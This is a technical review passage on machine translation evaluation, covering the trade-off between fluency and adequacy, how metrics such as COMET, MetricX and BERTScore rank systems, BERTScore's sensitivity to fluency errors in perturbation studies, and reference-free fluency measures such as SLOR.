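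Where fluency and adequacy trade off, a metric that responds only to meaning will correlate negatively with fluency. For example, it would score "stellte ... aus" above "gab". Grouping scores by input, as Perrella and colleagues recommend, can therefore understate how well a metric tracks fluency, whereas pooling them tends to overstate it. Holding adequacy constant would correct both errors by raising the grouped correlation and lowering the pooled one.

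## Which systems do metrics prefer when fluency and adequacy disagree?

Two translation systems form a discordant pair if one is more fluent and the other is more accurate. A metric that gives each system a single score has to rank one of them higher. Discordant pairs are the clearest evidence of what a metric rewards, because a perfect measure of fluency and a perfect measure of adequacy would rank every other pair the same way.

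### Why fluency and adequacy trade off

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that good systems cannot avoid the conflict between fluency and adequacy. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which makes clear that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses that information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

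Their proof needs formal definitions. The accuracy of a system *Q* is the negative of its average distortion Δ, which measures how far a candidate *c* is from the source *x* and the reference *r*:

$$A(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, r, c)\big]$$

Any measure can serve as Δ if it has a lower limit and reaches it when the candidate matches the reference. BLEU, chrF and BERTScore qualify once their signs are reversed. Flamich and colleagues also include COMET and MetricX, although they concede that the second condition is hard to prove for neural metrics.

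Naturalness depends on the distribution $Q_y$ of everything the system writes, whatever the input, and on the distribution $R_y$ of ordinary text in the target language:

$$N(Q) = -D(Q_y, R_y)$$

*D* is a distance that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could tell its collected output from a collection of texts originally written in that language. This standard is stricter than fluency, because a system that wrote only short, flawless sentences would be fluent but not perfectly natural. Flamich and colleagues show that an average fluency penalty roughly estimates such a distance, provided that ordinary text would get no penalties.

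The output distribution of the most accurate possible system depends on which texts it translates and how people translate them. Flamich and colleagues assume that $R_y$ depends on neither, since what counts as natural English should not change when the source language changes from German to Japanese. The system's output distribution could then match $R_y$ only by coincidence, so the most accurate system is almost never perfectly natural. A system could be perfectly natural by ignoring its input and printing random English sentences, but it would be useless for translation.

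The best accuracy available at a given level of naturalness is

$$A(N) = \max_{Q} A(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N$$

This curve cannot rise as *N* increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. If *D* is convex, the curve is also concave. A mixture that picks at random, for each text, between the best systems at two levels of naturalness has the average of their accuracies, and convexity guarantees that its naturalness is at least the average of the two levels. The best system at that average level must therefore be at least as accurate as the mixture. Once the curve starts to fall, each further equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

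A curve that never rises does not necessarily show a trade-off, since it could be flat, and the argument that it never rises would apply to any two qualities. The trade-off comes from the assumption that the standard of naturalness is independent of translation. Flamich and colleagues prove a related theorem for when human translations are the standard. If a source text has more than one possible human translation, no Δ has an optimum that reliably reproduces the distribution of human translations. Even if the optimum does so for one mix of source texts, it fails for some slightly different mix. This is because an average distortion cannot reward variety. If choosing at random between two translations is optimal, always using the same one is equally good.

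The theory implies that no single metric can lead developers to a system that is both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural. It gives no estimate of how much accuracy a system must lose to become more natural, and under the theory weak systems can still improve in both respects at once. It also doesn't apply to single sentences, many of which have translations that are both accurate and natural.

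Lim and colleagues offer an argument that does apply to single sentences. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation *y* given a source *x* satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

where *p*(*x* | *y*) measures accuracy and *p*(*y*) measures fluency. If a translator considers only translations that are about equally probable overall, the product is roughly constant, so one factor must fall when the other rises. Lim and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a translation model and found a trade-off for most source segments in three collections. However, the segments with the strongest trade-offs in the model's probabilities were not the ones with the strongest trade-offs in human ratings (the correlations were 0.00 and 0.02), so the argument explains the human ratings only loosely.

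Flamich and colleagues looked for the trade-off in English–German data from the 2024 WMT competition. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate each source text 1,024 times, then repeatedly selected the best translation of each text, varying the weights given to accuracy (chrF or COMET) and to predictability under a small language model. The curve fell and was concave, as predicted, and every system in the competition lay below it. The method overestimates what a real system could achieve, because it picks the best of many translations separately for each text.

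The competition's human ratings fit the theory too. Among the weaker systems, adequacy and fluency improved together, but among the best ones, higher adequacy tended to go with lower fluency. The evidence is a set of plots, and the pattern is clearest for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. A system from the company Unbabel had the best automatic scores, but human raters preferred others. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to its developers optimising it for COMET, which increased its adequacy but reduced its fluency.

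### How metrics rank discordant pairs

Shayegh and colleagues counted discordant system pairs in five sets of translations from 2023 and 2024, using separate MQM totals for adequacy and fluency. The share of discordant pairs ranged from 26% to 33% across the sets, and 133 of the 463 pairs were discordant overall.

They then checked which system each metric ranked higher. The metrics included AdequacyX, which they had trained only on adequacy penalties, and FluencyX, which they had trained only on fluency penalties. The figures below are averages over the five sets. The last column, calculated here from the published results, combines discordant and concordant pairs.

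| Score | Discordant pairs ranked by adequacy | Concordant pairs ranked correctly | All pairs ranked as by fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total human penalty | 86% | 100% | 76% |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 78% | 92% | 72% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% | 61% |
| chrF | 71% | 76% | 63% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% | 74% |
| AdequacyX | 65% | 93% | 77% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 perplexity | 38% | 81% | 76% |
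| FluencyX | 22% | 84% | 82% |

When one system is more fluent and the other more adequate, all the widely used translation metrics rank the more adequate system higher in most pairs. Comparing candidates with references does not fully explain this, because CometKiwi uses the source text instead and favours adequacy more than BLEU does. Perplexity tends to favour fluency, but it still ranks the more adequate system higher in 38% of these pairs.

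The last column shows how easily concordant pairs can hide this. COMET-22 agrees with the fluency ranking on 74% of all pairs but only 33% of discordant ones. AdequacyX was trained without a fluency penalty, yet it agrees with the fluency ranking on 77% of all pairs, more than perplexity does.

The averages hide large differences between the five sets. MetricX-24 ranked 94% of discordant pairs by adequacy in the 2023 English–German data, but only 42% in the 2024 data for the same languages. BLEU's share ranged from 43% (English–Spanish) to 88%. Each set has only 17 to 38 discordant pairs, and the same systems appear in many of them, so a few unusual systems can change a percentage a lot. The general lean towards adequacy is fairly well supported, but the gap between COMET-22 (67%) and MetricX-24 (64%) is too small to mean much on its own.

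Shayegh and colleagues also estimated how well a metric could agree with human fluency rankings if it measured only adequacy. They mixed the human adequacy scores with varying amounts of random noise and measured how well each mixture ranked the systems by adequacy and by fluency. Any agreement between these mixtures and the fluency ranking must come from the correlation between adequacy and fluency. They also made similar mixtures from the human fluency scores. BLEU, chrF, COMET and MetricX resembled the adequacy mixtures more than the fluency mixtures, while perplexity and FluencyX were close to the fluency mixtures.

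### How much a single error changes the score

The sensitivity test compares individual translations instead of whole systems. Shayegh and colleagues took pairs of translations of the same source segment that had equal fluency penalties but different adequacy penalties. They divided the difference in metric score by the difference in adequacy penalty and averaged the results. They then did the same for fluency, using pairs with equal adequacy penalties but different fluency penalties.

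One penalty point for adequacy corresponded to a change of 1.20 in BLEU, and one point for fluency to a change of 0.76, an adequacy-to-fluency ratio of about 1.6. A score that weighted all penalty points equally would have a ratio of 1. The ratio is 1.7 for chrF and COMET-22 and 1.5 for MetricX-24, but about 0.6 for FluencyX and 0.4 for perplexity. The popular metrics therefore respond to fluency errors, but less than to adequacy errors with the same penalty.

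Shayegh and colleagues also published a normalised version, in which FluencyX unexpectedly seems more sensitive to adequacy (0.20) than to fluency (0.15). They don't explain this, but the normalisation is probably the cause. It multiplies each figure by the spread of the corresponding penalties, which is about 2.5 times as large for adequacy as for fluency. That difference is enough to reverse the order.

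### What this suggests about BERTScore

Shayegh and colleagues did not test BERTScore, so it is unknown how often its rankings follow adequacy when fluency and adequacy disagree. The most similar metrics in their study are BLEU and chrF, which also compare the candidate with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. In the 2024 WMT results printed in *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024), a paper on combining metrics, BERTScore averaged 0.609 over system-level and segment-level tests, close to chrF's 0.606 and slightly above BLEU's 0.589.

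Those figures measure agreement with overall human scores, and two metrics can reach the same figure while making different mistakes, so they are only weak evidence that BERTScore treats discordant pairs as chrF does. The studies of single texts provide better evidence, since BERTScore usually correlated more closely with adequacy than with fluency in them. Together, these results make it likely that BERTScore also ranks most discordant pairs by adequacy, but they don't justify giving it a percentage. According to Flamich and colleagues' theory, a developer who kept optimising a system for BERTScore should eventually make its output less natural.

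### How the choice of systems decides which metric wins

Researchers usually judge translation metrics by how well they reproduce the ranking of systems by total penalty from human raters, which is roughly the adequacy penalty plus the fluency penalty. The quality that varies more between systems has more influence on this ranking. Suppose system A averages 1.0 penalty points for adequacy and 1.4 for fluency, while system B averages 1.6 and 1.1. B is more fluent, but A has the lower total (2.4 against 2.7) because the systems differ by 0.6 in adequacy and only 0.3 in fluency.

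In the five sets that Shayegh and colleagues analysed, systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency. The variance of their average penalties was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Ranking systems by total penalty put 96% of pairs of systems in the same order as ranking them by adequacy, but only 76% in the same order as ranking them by fluency. A metric that ignored fluency could therefore do very well in the standard test.

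There are two possible reasons for the larger variance. Annotators may give adequacy errors heavier penalties, or the systems in the competition may really differ more in adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues accept the heavier penalties as the judgement of experts and try to isolate the effect of the choice of systems with an F-statistic:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between systems}}{\text{variation within systems}}$$

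If annotators doubled every adequacy penalty, the numerator and denominator of *F* would grow by the same factor, so *F* would not change. The average *F* was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems contributed to the imbalance.

To correct it, they built **synthetic systems** from the existing translations. They ranked the real systems' translations of each source segment by adequacy penalty, then gave one synthetic system the best translation of every segment, the next system the second-best, and so on. This produced a group of systems that differ greatly in adequacy, and ranking by fluency penalty produced a second group that differ greatly in fluency. In the combined set, *F* was 94 for adequacy and 72 for fluency, and between 49% and 71% of pairs were discordant.

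This changed which metrics did best. The table gives the ranks of some of the 13 metrics and their pairwise accuracy against the total human penalty. "Retrained MetricX" is a version that Shayegh and colleagues trained only on MQM penalties.

| Metric | Real systems | Synthetic systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4th) | 0.847 (1st) |
| Retrained MetricX | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
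| BLEU | 0.726 (11th) | 0.726 (10th) |
| FluencyX | 0.697 (13th) | 0.676 (12th) |

CometKiwi 22 XXL beat the retrained MetricX on the real systems but lost to it on the synthetic ones. Shayegh and colleagues attribute the reversal to CometKiwi's stronger bias towards adequacy. That can't be the full explanation, since AdequacyX came first on the synthetic systems and FluencyX stayed near the bottom. Even on the synthetic systems, the total human penalty agreed with adequacy in 74% of discordant pairs, because adequacy errors still carried heavier penalties.

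How strongly a metric appears to favour adequacy over fluency also depends on the systems being compared. BLEU ranked the more adequate system higher in 71% of discordant pairs among the real systems but in 59% among the synthetic ones, while COMET-22's share rose from 67% to 73%. These percentages therefore describe a metric's behaviour on a particular set of systems, and the same would be true of any figure for BERTScore.

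### Reweighting real systems

Shayegh and Kazemi reject this solution, although Shayegh also led the earlier study. They argue that nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like, so nobody can say how much of an imbalance is bias. They also consider the synthetic systems unrealistic. Regrouping a fixed set of translations to increase the variation between systems necessarily reduces the variation within them. That distorts soft pairwise accuracy, which uses the variation within systems to estimate how certain a ranking is.

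Their alternative is to keep the real systems and give some of them more weight than others. The researcher chooses the balance between adequacy and fluency, which they call *β*:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}} + \sigma^2_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Both variances are weighted variances of the systems' average penalties. *β* ranges from 0, when the systems differ only in fluency, to 1, when they differ only in adequacy. With the average variances from the earlier study, *β* is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.

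Many sets of weights can produce the same *β*. Shayegh and Kazemi choose the one closest to equal weights, by minimising the sum of the squared weights. The inverse of that sum is the effective sample size, roughly the number of systems that still count. Here is an invented example with three systems:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Equal weights (*β* = 0.8) | Weights for *β* = 0.5 |
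|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

All the variation in adequacy comes from System B, so balancing fluency and adequacy almost removes that system from the test. The effective sample size falls from 3 to about 2.3.

The average of 0.75 is a poor guide to any particular competition. Across eleven WMT data sets from 2021 to 2024, *β* with equal weights ranged from 0.23 (English–German in 2021) to 0.995 (Japanese–Chinese in 2024). It was below 0.5 in three of the 2021 sets, including both sets of translated TED talks, so the systems in those sets differed more in fluency than in adequacy. The standard test therefore typically favours adequacy in the later data, but not in every year. The variances also differ between the two papers. For Japanese–Chinese in 2024, the earlier paper's figures imply a *β* of 0.80 rather than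 0.995, although both papers appear to use the same 13 systems.

To check that *β* works as intended, Shayegh and Kazemi altered the scores of existing metrics by known amounts, adding some of the human adequacy score and subtracting some of the fluency score. This gave them versions of each metric in a known order from most fluency-oriented to most adequacy-oriented. As *β* increased, the reweighted test increasingly favoured the adequacy-oriented versions in all eleven data sets. BERTScore was one of the metrics they altered, but they report only averages over all metrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERTScore itself leans towards fluency or adequacy.

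Shayegh and Kazemi then compared versions of MetricX and xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, at different values of *β*. In the 2023 Chinese–English data, the metrics' ranking changed several times as *β* varied. In the 2024 English–German data, it stayed largely the same. They chose these two data sets to illustrate the possible outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show which is more common.

Reweighting can only use differences among the real systems. In the Japanese–Chinese data, nearly all pairs differ mainly in adequacy, and no set of weights can bring *β* below 0.41. Extreme values of *β* also put most of the weight on a few systems, which makes the result less reliable. The same *β* can produce a different lean in different data sets, partly because the formula leaves out the correlation between adequacy and fluency. The value of *β* also depends on how researchers classify borderline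 errors, such as ill-chosen technical terms, and on noise in the annotations, which the method does not correct for.

The ranking of metrics depends on which translation systems are included, even when *β* is fixed. When Shayegh and Kazemi removed one system at a time and ranked the metrics again, the average Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings was between 0.67 and 0.89, depending on the data set. Something else about the choice of systems must also affect which metric ranks highest, but they have not yet identified it.

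## Which fluency errors does BERTScore miss?

A correlation summarises many texts at once, so it can't show which errors a metric misses. To find out, researchers take a good text, introduce one known type of error and check whether the score falls. Even if it does, the metric can still score an ungrammatical near copy of the reference above a fluent paraphrase.

Hanna and Bojar set three requirements for a good metric. Two correct translations of a sentence should score close to 1 when compared with each other. A faulty translation should score lower than a correct one, and the worse of two faulty translations should score lower. They tested BERTScore on three collections of texts, using rescaled F1 scores.

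### Function words and punctuation

TQ-AutoTest contains German sentences that are hard to translate for a known reason, along with correct and incorrect English translations. Hanna and Bojar used one correct translation as the reference and checked whether the other correct one scored higher than every incorrect one. It did in 75.5% of cases with BERTScore and 36.2% with BLEU. Random scoring would produce this result about 38% of the time, because 71% of the examples had two incorrect translations and the rest had one.

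| Source of difficulty | Correct translation scored higher | Average score between two correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 100% | 0.804 |
| Multi-word expressions | 100% | 0.874 |
| Names and terminology | 85.7% | 0.859 |
| Questions and long-distance dependencies | 82.4% | 0.849 |
| Coordination and ellipsis | 80.0% | 0.885 |
| Subordinate clauses | 75.0% | 0.763 |
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 73.6% | 0.795 |
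| Composition, such as phrasal verbs | 60.0% | 0.852 |
| Agreement (other than verbs) | 60.0% | 0.830 |
| Function words | 42.9% | 0.712 |
| Punctuation | 40.0% | 0.864 |
| All | 75.5% | 0.815 |

BERTScore was always right about ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, where a mistake usually puts a completely wrong word into the sentence. It was close to chance for function words and punctuation, where a mistake often leaves the content intact. However, some of these categories have as few as five examples. The figures of 40% and 42.9% match two out of five and three out of seven, so a single different result would change either one by 14 to 20 points.

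Hanna and Bojar illustrate the problem with an example whose reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" A correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?" The incorrect ones are "You're crazy, or?", which copies the German "oder?", and "You're crazy, are not you?" Any English speaker would notice that these are wrong, but all three candidates differ from the reference only in the few short words after "You're crazy". The incorrect "are not you" is even closer in wording to "aren't you" than the correct "right" is.

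### When the faulty text resembles the reference

The second collection, PE2rr, contains real German–English machine translations from 2016 or earlier, with every error labelled. Each translation comes with two correct versions, an independent human translation and a "post-edit", which is a corrected copy of the machine's output. One machine translation reads "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features." The post-edit keeps this wording and inserts the missing "who" and "have". The independent translation begins "Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso" and ends with "several common characteristics".

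The result depends almost entirely on which correct version is the reference. The percentages show how often the other correct version scored higher than the machine translation, so guessing would give 50%.

| Error in the machine translation | Sentences | Independent translation as reference | Post-edit as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated word | 55 | 100% | 72.7% |
| Wrong inflection | 72 | 100% | 50.0% |
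| Wrong derivation | 16 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Contraction | 14 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Missing word | 164 | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word | 171 | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong word order | 135 | 97.0% | 44.4% |

When the independent translation is the reference, the two candidates are the machine translation and its corrected version. Both differ from the reference in the same harmless ways, so the difference in their scores comes from the errors, and BERTScore nearly always scores the corrected version higher. When the post-edit is the reference, the faulty translation shares most of its words with the reference, while the correct one is worded differently. BERTScore then performs at or below chance for every error type except untranslated words. BLEU does far worse, preferring the correct translation less than 13% of the time in every category.

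These figures don't isolate fluency errors, because a sentence with a wrong inflection may also have a wrong word and so count in both rows. With the post-edit as the reference, accuracy rose with the number of errors, so BERTScore was least accurate on translations that were nearly right.

### What one error costs

BERTScore does better on learner English, which is a purer test of grammar. Hanna and Bojar used essays by non-native speakers in which eleven annotators had independently corrected each sentence. They took one annotator's corrected version as the reference and made two candidates from a second annotator's corrections, one with every error corrected and one with between one and five errors left in. With one correction made, part of a sentence reads "if the situation keeps go on in this unexpected trend". They used a third annotator's version as an alternative correct text.

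| Errors left in | With the errors | Same version, corrected | Third annotator's version | Cost of the errors | Gap between the correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.865 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.847 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

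Sentences with errors always had a lower average BERTScore than their corrected versions, while BLEU did not reliably separate the two. But the effect is tiny: one error lowers BERTScore by 0.009, which would be about 0.0015 on the raw scale of the default English model. Two error-free versions by different annotators differ by more than that, 0.015.

The gap of 0.015 is partly a product of how Hanna and Bojar selected the sentences. For the row with one error, they kept only sentences in which the second annotator had made at least one correction, while the third annotator might have changed nothing. Someone who changes more will probably produce a version that differs more from everyone else's, so this rule lowers the second annotator's score relative to the third's. Without the rule, the two averages should be about equal, because both would compare correct versions by two arbitrary annotators.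 The 0.015 is therefore closer to the average effect of heavier editing than to the typical difference between two correct versions of a sentence. Heavier editing is harmless, but it lowers the score more than a grammatical error does.

The selection also affects comparisons between rows. The average score falls by 0.029 between sentences with one error and sentences with five, and Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore ranks worse sentences below better ones. But the average score of the corrected versions falls by the same amount, because annotators' corrections diverge more in sentences that need more of them. The average gap between a sentence's score and its corrected version's score is therefore no larger with five errors than with one. The table is good evidence that errors lower the score, but not that additional errors lower it further.

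### Larger damage tests

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested BERTScore on more kinds of fluency damage. It applied ten types, each at several strengths, to human translations and summaries. "She went to the office" might become "She go to the office", "She to went the office" or "She went to to the office". Other tests removed articles or prepositions, altered punctuation or cut off the end of the text. A metric passed if its average score over the data set kept falling as the damage increased.

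BERTScore passed all of these tests except truncation. It was also not among the metrics that failed when He and colleagues added ten or more copies of a text's last four words, even though its greedy matching does not directly penalise repetition.

BERTScore failed the **truncation** test on news summaries. As He and colleagues cut more from the end, recall fell but precision rose, and F1 did not fall. They suspect that different summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the words that match worst. A summary that stops mid-sentence could therefore score as well as the complete one. Truncated translations lost points, probably because the candidate and reference were so similar that any missing part was easy to detect.

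He et al. recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. But recall also has a weakness, since it rose from 0.266 to 0.332 when they submitted the whole news article as its own summary.

These tests set a low bar, since a metric passes if its average score falls at all. BLEU passed all of them on translations, although it usually correlates less well with human ratings than BERTScore does. An average can also hide individual failures. He and colleagues wrote a program that searched for word changes that BERTScore would not penalise. It turned "He thinks" into "They thinks", "This is waiting" into "These is waiting" and "a 44 year old" into "an 44 year old", and each change raised the score by between 0.17% and 0.52%. The effect did not hold when they applied such changes to the whole data set. BERTScore therefore misses some agreement errors, but no simple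 rule predicts which ones.

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on English translations from ten languages, using 35 types of damage, most with about 1,000 examples each. The fluency errors included wrong tenses, wrong prepositions, swapped words and "him" in place of "he". Metrics built on language models, including BERTScore, gave the undamaged translation the higher score much more often than word-overlap metrics did. As in the easier PE2rr test, the two candidates differ only in the damage, so the results don't show whether an error would affect the score more than a difference in wording would.

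BERTScore was highly sensitive to untranslated words but only weakly sensitive to pronouns of the wrong gender, although Karpinska and colleagues class untranslated words as the less serious error.

### Does the score fall far enough?

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked whether the score falls as far as a person's rating would. Their fluency items were:

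| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Jumbled word order | We badminton every evening play. |
| Subject–verb disagreement | He don't know how to bake. |
| Dropped small words | Bank willing to approve the loan. |
| Spelling error | Make the most of evry opportunity presented to you. |
| Wrong punctuation | Could you let me know, if I can meet him now or later. |

Fifteen annotators rated how serious each type of damage was. With human scores *h* and metric scores *m* both on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviation is

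$$s = (h_{\text{damaged}} - h_{\text{original}}) - (m_{\text{damaged}} - m_{\text{original}})$$

If people would lower a rating from 1 to 0.4 and the metric falls only from 1 to 0.9, the deviation is −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. A deviation of 0 means that the rating and the metric fell by the same amount.

The clearest result for BERTScore is that it penalised jumbled word order less than people did, while BLEURT and MoverScore came close to the human penalties. The results of He et al. don't contradict this, since a score can fall every time but by less than human ratings do.

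There are two reasons for caution. First, Sai and colleagues asked the annotators how much the damage altered a sentence's "meaning/essence", a question poorly suited to spelling mistakes. Second, the formula compares the absolute sizes of the drops in score. Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale, so unless the conversion to a 0–1 scale spreads them out, BERTScore will deviate from human judgements on any serious error, even one it detects every time.

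### Languages that the model barely knows

BERTScore can miss errors much worse than a wrong preposition if its language model was trained on little or no text in the language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had commercial models from 2024 and 2025 translate English into these two West African languages. They calculated BERTScore with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model whose training data included Hausa but not Fongbe. Three speakers of each language rated the translations on five-point scales.

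| Language | System | Human fluency | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.27 | 0.880 |
| Fongbe | GPT-4o mini | 1.11 | 0.860 |
| Fongbe | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.04 | 0.884 |
| Hausa | GPT-4o mini | 4.51 | 0.876 |
| Hausa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.28 | 0.878 |
| Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.54 | 0.877 |

Claude's Fongbe translations got almost the lowest possible fluency rating but the highest BERTScore in the table, 0.884. That is slightly above the BERTScore of its Hausa translations, which people rated at 4.28. People also rated Claude's Fongbe translations lower overall than Gemini's (1.03 against 2.20), although Claude's had the higher BERTScore. BERTScores for Fongbe ranged only from 0.860 to 0.884 among the systems that people rated. A fourth system, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.832, but nobody rated its translations because its BLEU score was so poor.

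Adjovi and colleagues blame the embeddings. Different texts in the same language had an average similarity of 0.996 in Fongbe and 0.995 in Hausa, so the model hardly distinguished between them. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not report the average similarity for a language in which BERTScore is known to work, and high similarity between unrelated texts is common in such models.

Faulty references could also explain part of the mismatch. A sample of 50 Fongbe references averaged 2.94 out of 5 for quality, and some were corrupted or in the wrong language. The comparison has other weaknesses too. The human ratings cover 50 sentences per system and the BERTScores 2,500, and the Fongbe raters rated their own reading ability at only 3 out of 5. None of this makes BERTScore usable for Fongbe, since a user would have the same model and probably similar references.

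Some languages that researchers have neglected don't have this problem. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. For translation, the metrics generally tracked fluency better than adequacy, the reverse of most results for BERTScore. The paper also tested 144 versions of BERTScore, varying the model, the layer and the choice of precision, recall or F1. The version that agreed best with the human ratings used IndicBERT, a model designed for Indian languages, rather than a general multilingual model.

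### Fluent wording that loses points

The same tests suggest roughly how much BERTScore can mark down a fluent text for harmless differences in wording. In the learner essays, sentences with five errors left in scored 0.812 on average. In PE2rr, the independent translation and the post-edit are both correct, yet they scored only 0.587 against each other. The learner sentences scored higher because they and their references were edits of the same original. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore is sensitive to style and may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing closely related systems or several outputs of one system.

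A recent medical study found the same problem. *Beyond Fluency*, a 2026 benchmark of spine MRI reports, altered reports in harmless and harmful ways and measured how far the scores fell:

| Change to the report | Fall in BERTScore | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial change of structure | 11.5% | No |
| Paraphrase | 6.6% | No |
| Reversed negation | 6.6% | Yes |
| Exchanged medical terms | 5.5% | Yes |
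| Swapped anatomical location | 5.3% | Yes |

Paraphrasing a report lowered its score as much as reversing a finding did, and superficially changing its structure lowered the score almost twice as much. The harmful changes here are adequacy errors, but a report that is only worded differently loses points whether the metric is used to measure fluency or accuracy.

Sai and colleagues report the opposite. BERTScore hardly fell when they replaced a text with another correct reference, and human ratings didn't fall either. The difference may come from BERTScore's scale. If the scores barely move for any change, they will match human ratings for harmless changes but not for serious damage, which is largely what Sai and colleagues found.

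Dialects are a good test for this kind of unfairness because a perfectly fluent sentence can look unlike a reference in another variety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) adapts a test by Sun and colleagues to dialects. It takes two translations that human raters gave full marks and makes a copy of one, changing a word or two so that the meaning is wrong. A metric fails if it scores the altered copy as at least as close to the original translation as the other correct translation is. Like the PE2rr test with the post-edit as reference, this compares a small but real error with a large but harmless difference in wording.

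## Do reference-free metrics and language-model judges measure fluency better?

Fluency depends only on the candidate text, so in principle a metric can measure it without a reference, and then it can't penalise a fluent text for being worded differently from the reference. But a reference-free metric doesn't necessarily measure fluency. CometKiwi compares the candidate with the source text and still mostly rewards adequacy. COMET-QE, another source-based metric, failed a test in which He and colleagues removed articles such as "the" from the candidates.

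More direct ways to measure fluency are to calculate how probable the text is, train a model on examples of good and bad writing, or ask a large language model for a rating.

### Perplexity and SLOR

A language model can assign a probability to each word in a sentence, given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence *S*, written $p_M(S)$. If |*S*| is the number of words, perplexity is

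$$\text{PPL}(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|} \ln p_M(S)\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely words. Grammatical errors usually make a sentence less probable and so raise its perplexity. Rare words do the same, even in a fluent sentence.

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for this. It subtracts the log-probability that the words would have if each occurred independently at its usual frequency, $p_u(S)$:

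$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\big)$$

Higher SLOR is better. Kann and colleagues, in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate the idea with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent although "Tuvalu" is much rarer than "France". The table adds a scrambled version and invented probabilities.

| Sentence | ln *p*<sub>M</sub> | ln *p*<sub>u</sub> | Perplexity | SLOR |
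|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a citizen of France | −15.0 | −36.0 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu | −20.4 | −41.4 | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| He is citizen of a France | −20.4 | −36.0 | 30.0 | 2.6 |

Perplexity is the same for the Tuvalu sentence and the scrambled one. SLOR is the same for the two fluent sentences and lower for the scrambled one.

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR, computed with a small language model trained on news, on 2,955 texts that four systems had shortened. People had rated the texts for fluency on a three-point scale. SLOR's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.43 for ROUGE-L with three to five references and 0.41 for ROUGE-L with one.

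The correction for rare words raised the correlation from 0.40, for the average log-probability per word, to 0.45. Perplexity reached only 0.33, so comparing against it overstates the benefit of the correction. Perplexity ranks sentences exactly as the average log-probability does, but its exponential stretches the differences between the least probable sentences, which weakens a linear correlation.

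SLOR's advantage also depended on which system wrote the texts. For one system, SLOR's correlation was 0.26 and ROUGE-L's was 0.01. For the most fluent system, ROUGE-L's correlation was higher, at 0.47 against SLOR's 0.36. Putting the two scores on a common scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.50 across systems, so the references contained some information that the probabilities lacked. Part of that information may have been about adequacy, which usually correlates with fluency.

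The BERTScore paper probably used the same collection of texts for its compression test. But ROUGE-L correlated with grammar much more weakly in that test, so the two set-ups must have differed, and it is unclear whether SLOR or BERTScore does better on these texts.

Researchers still use SLOR to predict how acceptable people find a sentence. For example, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses it as a control variable in studying how people judge certain anomalous sentences.

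### GRUEN

*GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (Zhu and Bhat, 2020) combined probability with a model trained to recognise grammatical errors. Its metric, GRUEN, adds up separate scores for grammar, repetition, focus and coherence, all computed from the candidate text alone.

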